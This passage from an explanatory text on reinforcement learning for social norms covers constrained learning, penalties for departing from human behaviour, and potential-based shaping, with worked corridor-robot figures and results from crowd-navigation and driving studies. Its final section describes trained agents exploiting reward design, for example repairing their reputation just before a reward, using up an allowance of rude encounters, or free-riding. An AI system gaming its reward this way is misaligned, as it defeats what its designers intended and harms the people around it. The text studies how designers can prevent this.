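where the designer chooses the limit d. A common method trains the agent on R − λC, raising λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. The program therefore finds the penalty, and the designer can state the norm in its own units, such as near misses per day. This also allows limits on averages, which no reward function can express on its own.

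The limit also applies only on average, so a robot can satisfy it while giving some people no consideration. Suppose the corridor robot may brush past at most 10% of the people it meets. It earns the most by brushing past one person in ten and giving way to the rest, for an average return of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a simulated robot crossing a room with 20 people. The robot predicts where each person will walk and draws a zone around each predicted position, widening the zones when its recent predictions have been poor. The constraint limits how far the robot intrudes into these zones, because collisions would be too rare to give it regular feedback.

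| Measure | Same network, no constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Time spent in people's paths | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Average trip time | 13.4 | 17.5 |
| Collisions when a fifth of the people may rush | 23.0% | 12.8% |

The constraint halved the collisions but made trips 31% longer. The last row shows that a limit learned with one crowd doesn't fully carry over to another. Yao and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot in sparse and dense crowds without retraining it.

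When several agents learn together, the training method can matter as much as the constraint. *CARGO* (2026) compared three ways of handling safety constraints for cars merging in light traffic. Its own method had a crash rate of 2.0%, against 16.7% for a method that projects each policy update back towards the safe range and 22.7% for MAPPO with an adjustable penalty. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), robots had to stay connected while travelling to their goals. Those trained without the constraint did so in fewer than 1% of episodes, and the two best constrained methods succeeded in only 55% to 57%.

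A program that blocks forbidden actions, as HAVA does for written rules, can enforce a limit at every step. But the forbidden actions have to be identifiable in each situation, so this approach works better for speed limits than for courtesy.

### Staying close to human behaviour

Recorded behaviour can supply a norm that nobody has written down. The usual method first trains a model to predict what people do, then adds a penalty for departing from it:

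training loss = task loss + λ × KL(human model ‖ agent).

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it is zero if the agent chooses each action as often as the human model does, and it is large if the agent almost never does something that people often do.

The penalty pulls the agent towards following the norm as often as people do, rather than always. Suppose people in the corridor give way 90% of the time. A robot that maximises its return minus the penalty then gives way about 68% of the time with λ = 1 and 88% with λ = 5. Its rate never exceeds 90%, however large λ becomes.

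In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers that shared the road with copies of themselves. The task reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training covered about 60 years of simulated driving, but a model of human driving learned from as little as 30 minutes of real driving. The team then put each trained driver among vehicles that replayed recorded human trips.

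| Measure | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

A model that only imitated people needed 52 days of data to reach an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The penalty also cut the share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour from 23.3% to 2.0%. In videos, the regularised drivers kept longer distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. But they left the road more often, and their at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% on 200 especially difficult scenarios. The replayed vehicles couldn't react to them, so these tests don't show how a real driver would respond.

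*SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar penalty and adds a reward for actions that are likely under its model of human driving. Both methods depend on what the recordings contain. The junction car that learned only from data learned to speed from its reference drivers. In the pedestrian and vehicle game, though, Yang and colleagues found that agents trained on only the best human games did worse than agents trained on all of them, apparently because the best games didn't show how people recover from a bad start.

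### Using potential-based shaping afterwards

The invariance theorem applies to any base reward, including a corrected one. Lu and colleagues likewise showed that potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria of whatever game the designer shapes. A designer can therefore first correct the base reward so that following the norm is optimal, then add a potential to help agents learn the norm sooner.

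In the corridor, a penalty of 2 reduces the return for brushing past to 8, while giving way still returns 9. A potential of 12 on the waiting state doesn't change these returns, but it raises the immediate reward for starting to wait to 10.8. A Q-learner with this potential but no penalty gave way 15 times and then stopped. When the penalty is added, the estimate for waiting settles at 9, which is still above the 8 for brushing past, so the robot keeps giving way.

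Shaping fits the other methods too, with some care:

- In constrained learning, a potential added only to the task reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the costs alone, so the best policy within the limit stays the best.
- With shared rewards, a potential can help agents find the cooperative equilibrium if several remain and the game lasts more than one step.
- With HAVA, the program has to add the shaping reward after multiplying by the reputation. Otherwise an agent could gain 4.5 for entering a state with a potential of 5 while its reputation is 1, then lose 10 instead of 5 for leaving with a reputation of 0.

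A designer who hasn't decided how to weigh the norm against the task can treat them as separate objectives. The *Pareto front* is the set of trade-offs where improving either objective would worsen the other. Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping leaves this front unchanged, for one agent or several.

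### Can agents exploit the change?

Without policy invariance, agents can exploit the designer's mistakes. The examples above include a driver that is predictable because it never yields, an agent that repairs its reputation just before a reward, a robot that uses up its allowance of rude encounters, and a team member that free-rides on the others' work.

But agents also exploit a base reward that omits the norm. The drivers that Cornelisse and colleagues trained without human data had no faulty norm term to exploit, yet they drove fast and threaded through narrow gaps because a discounted reward is worth more the sooner it arrives. They finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the regularised drivers. The junction car with only written rules accelerated abruptly for a similar reason.

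The reply only justifies correcting a reward that is wrong. If the base reward was right, a badly written penalty introduces a fault, whereas the same mistake in a potential would only have affected learning. The choice therefore depends on whether the designer trusts the base reward more than the description of the norm. If the norm must change the optimum, a small change leaves less to exploit. Varys and colleagues slow the recovery of reputation just enough to make the compliant route the better one, and Willis and colleagues look for the largest share of its reward that an agent can keep and still cooperate. In either case, the designer needs a measure of success that the agent was not trained on, such as the severity of its crashes or the score of the people it meets.
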